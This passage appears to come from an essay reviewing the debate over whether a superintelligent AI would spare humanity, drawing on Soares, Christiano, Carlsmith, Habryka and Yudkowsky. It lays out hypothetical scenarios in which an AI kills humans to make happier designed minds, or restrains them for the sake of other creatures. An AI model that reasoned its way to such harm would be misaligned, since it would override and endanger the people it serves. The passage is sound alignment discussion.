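If the AI wants as much contentment as possible, it spends its whole budget on designed minds and no human survives. With a larger budget, it would only make more designed minds. Keeping one person alive means giving up 1,000 designed minds, so the AI would have to value that person's survival, apart from their contentment, at more than 999.4 contented minds. It could also choose to keep people alive if it valued each additional designed mind less than the one before.

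Concern for a kind of creature doesn't always protect its individual members. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that horses still exist, although they are no longer economically useful, because some people enjoy having them around. Yet many of the horses that tractors replaced became animal food. Soares adds that to keep humans for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it would enjoy whatever puppets it could make by taking humans apart.

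Christiano can reply that the AI with the designed minds isn't kind in his sense, because he means concern for creatures that already exist. He thinks most people who found that a weaker species hated their "help" would find out what the creatures wanted and let them live, though killing them and replacing them with happier ones might appeal to some utilitarians. Ryan Greenblatt similarly expects that, even after long reflection, most people would want to preserve anyone who objected to dying. Another reader pointed out that humans who feared harming an alien species by helping it could leave it alone.

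Christiano and Greenblatt are probably right about how most people would treat a species that could talk to them and that they had no reason to kill. But their reply makes the first part of the argument harder to use. A mind with thousands of preferences may well have one that concerns weak agents in some way, but it is less likely to have one that protects existing individuals from death, unwanted improvement, and replacement by a thousand happier individuals.

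### Niceness towards those who want something else

The AI that prefers designed minds reasons much like a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare. Carlsmith also compares utilitarians to Yudkowsky's imagined AI that wants only paperclips. He points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have reason to replace human bodies with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, so an AI could kill everyone even if it shared a recognisably human moral theory.

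Carlsmith thinks that giving others' preferences some weight of their own prevents this. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society Fridman would want to change. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to get out, and Fridman eventually agreed.

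Carlsmith then imagines a sect of people who spend their money on paperclips but are kind and scrupulously law-abiding. They become the most powerful group on Earth by honest means and plan to turn most of the universe into paperclips, while leaving everyone else secure and with plenty of space. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have, because the sect respects other people's boundaries.

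If Carlsmith is right, an AI could spare humans without sharing their tastes. It would need to respect their lives and at least some of their property, which may be easier to achieve than sharing all human values. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of agents would arrive at this ethic, and he leaves open whether AIs will. He also admits that it is hard to say when something belongs to somebody, or whether wild animals have a right to their territory. An AI could therefore respect our ownership of houses but decide that nobody owns sunlight.

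Niceness of this kind can also permit interference. Yudkowsky gave his imaginary aliens an equivalent of factory farming so that Fridman would have a reason to take over, and Carlsmith agrees that preventing suffering can justify crossing boundaries. Chickens outnumber humans by about three to one, so an AI that was kind to every weak creature might decide to restrain humans, although it wouldn't have to kill them.

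One reader argued that people learned to care for others properly only because those who were cared for badly objected, and often had enough power to make others listen. He thought a medieval person with the powers of a superintelligence would probably make even their loved ones miserable. An AI's concern for humans might begin just as crudely, and humans far weaker than the AI would have no way to make it care for them better.

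### Concern that changes as the AI thinks

Oliver Habryka thinks an AI of roughly human ability might have something like kindness, though he considers it unlikely. He expects the AI to abandon or reinterpret the concept as it becomes more intelligent. People once cared about pleasing gods in the sky, and many of their descendants stopped because they no longer believed those gods existed, not because they became harsher. A superintelligence might find "existing weak agents" an equally confused category. It might decide that kindness meant caring about all possible minds, or about an ideal human very different from actual humans.

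Christiano replies that utilitarians typically won't spare even a trillionth of available resources for those who already exist, but that this unwillingness is rare among other people. Another participant argues that an AI that starts with any kindness would steer its development towards something it could still recognise as kind. Habryka accepts that the AI would approve of the result, but doubts that we would. His example is people who reason their way to a form of utilitarianism that they endorse but he finds horrifying.

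In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares take much the same view as Habryka. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that one of an AI's billions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want", and they expect its other preferences to distort this one. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they describe the human wish to preserve nature as another contingent drive. Even people who have it might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children or give anaesthetics to animals that parasites eat alive. They think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

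Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and will give humans a matching share of the future. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI has to care about us "in precisely the right way, at least a tiny amount". They don't rule out survival in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, but they think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

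The distortion argument is persuasive if a superintelligence pursues every preference as far as it can, but weaker if one of those preferences is to leave certain beings alone, because the AI would then have a reason not to edit them. A person can wish that a neighbour had better taste in music and never consider changing the neighbour's brain. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this restraint is peculiar to humans. Nobody has observed a mind that could rewrite its own values, so neither side can cite a case where such restraint lasted or failed.
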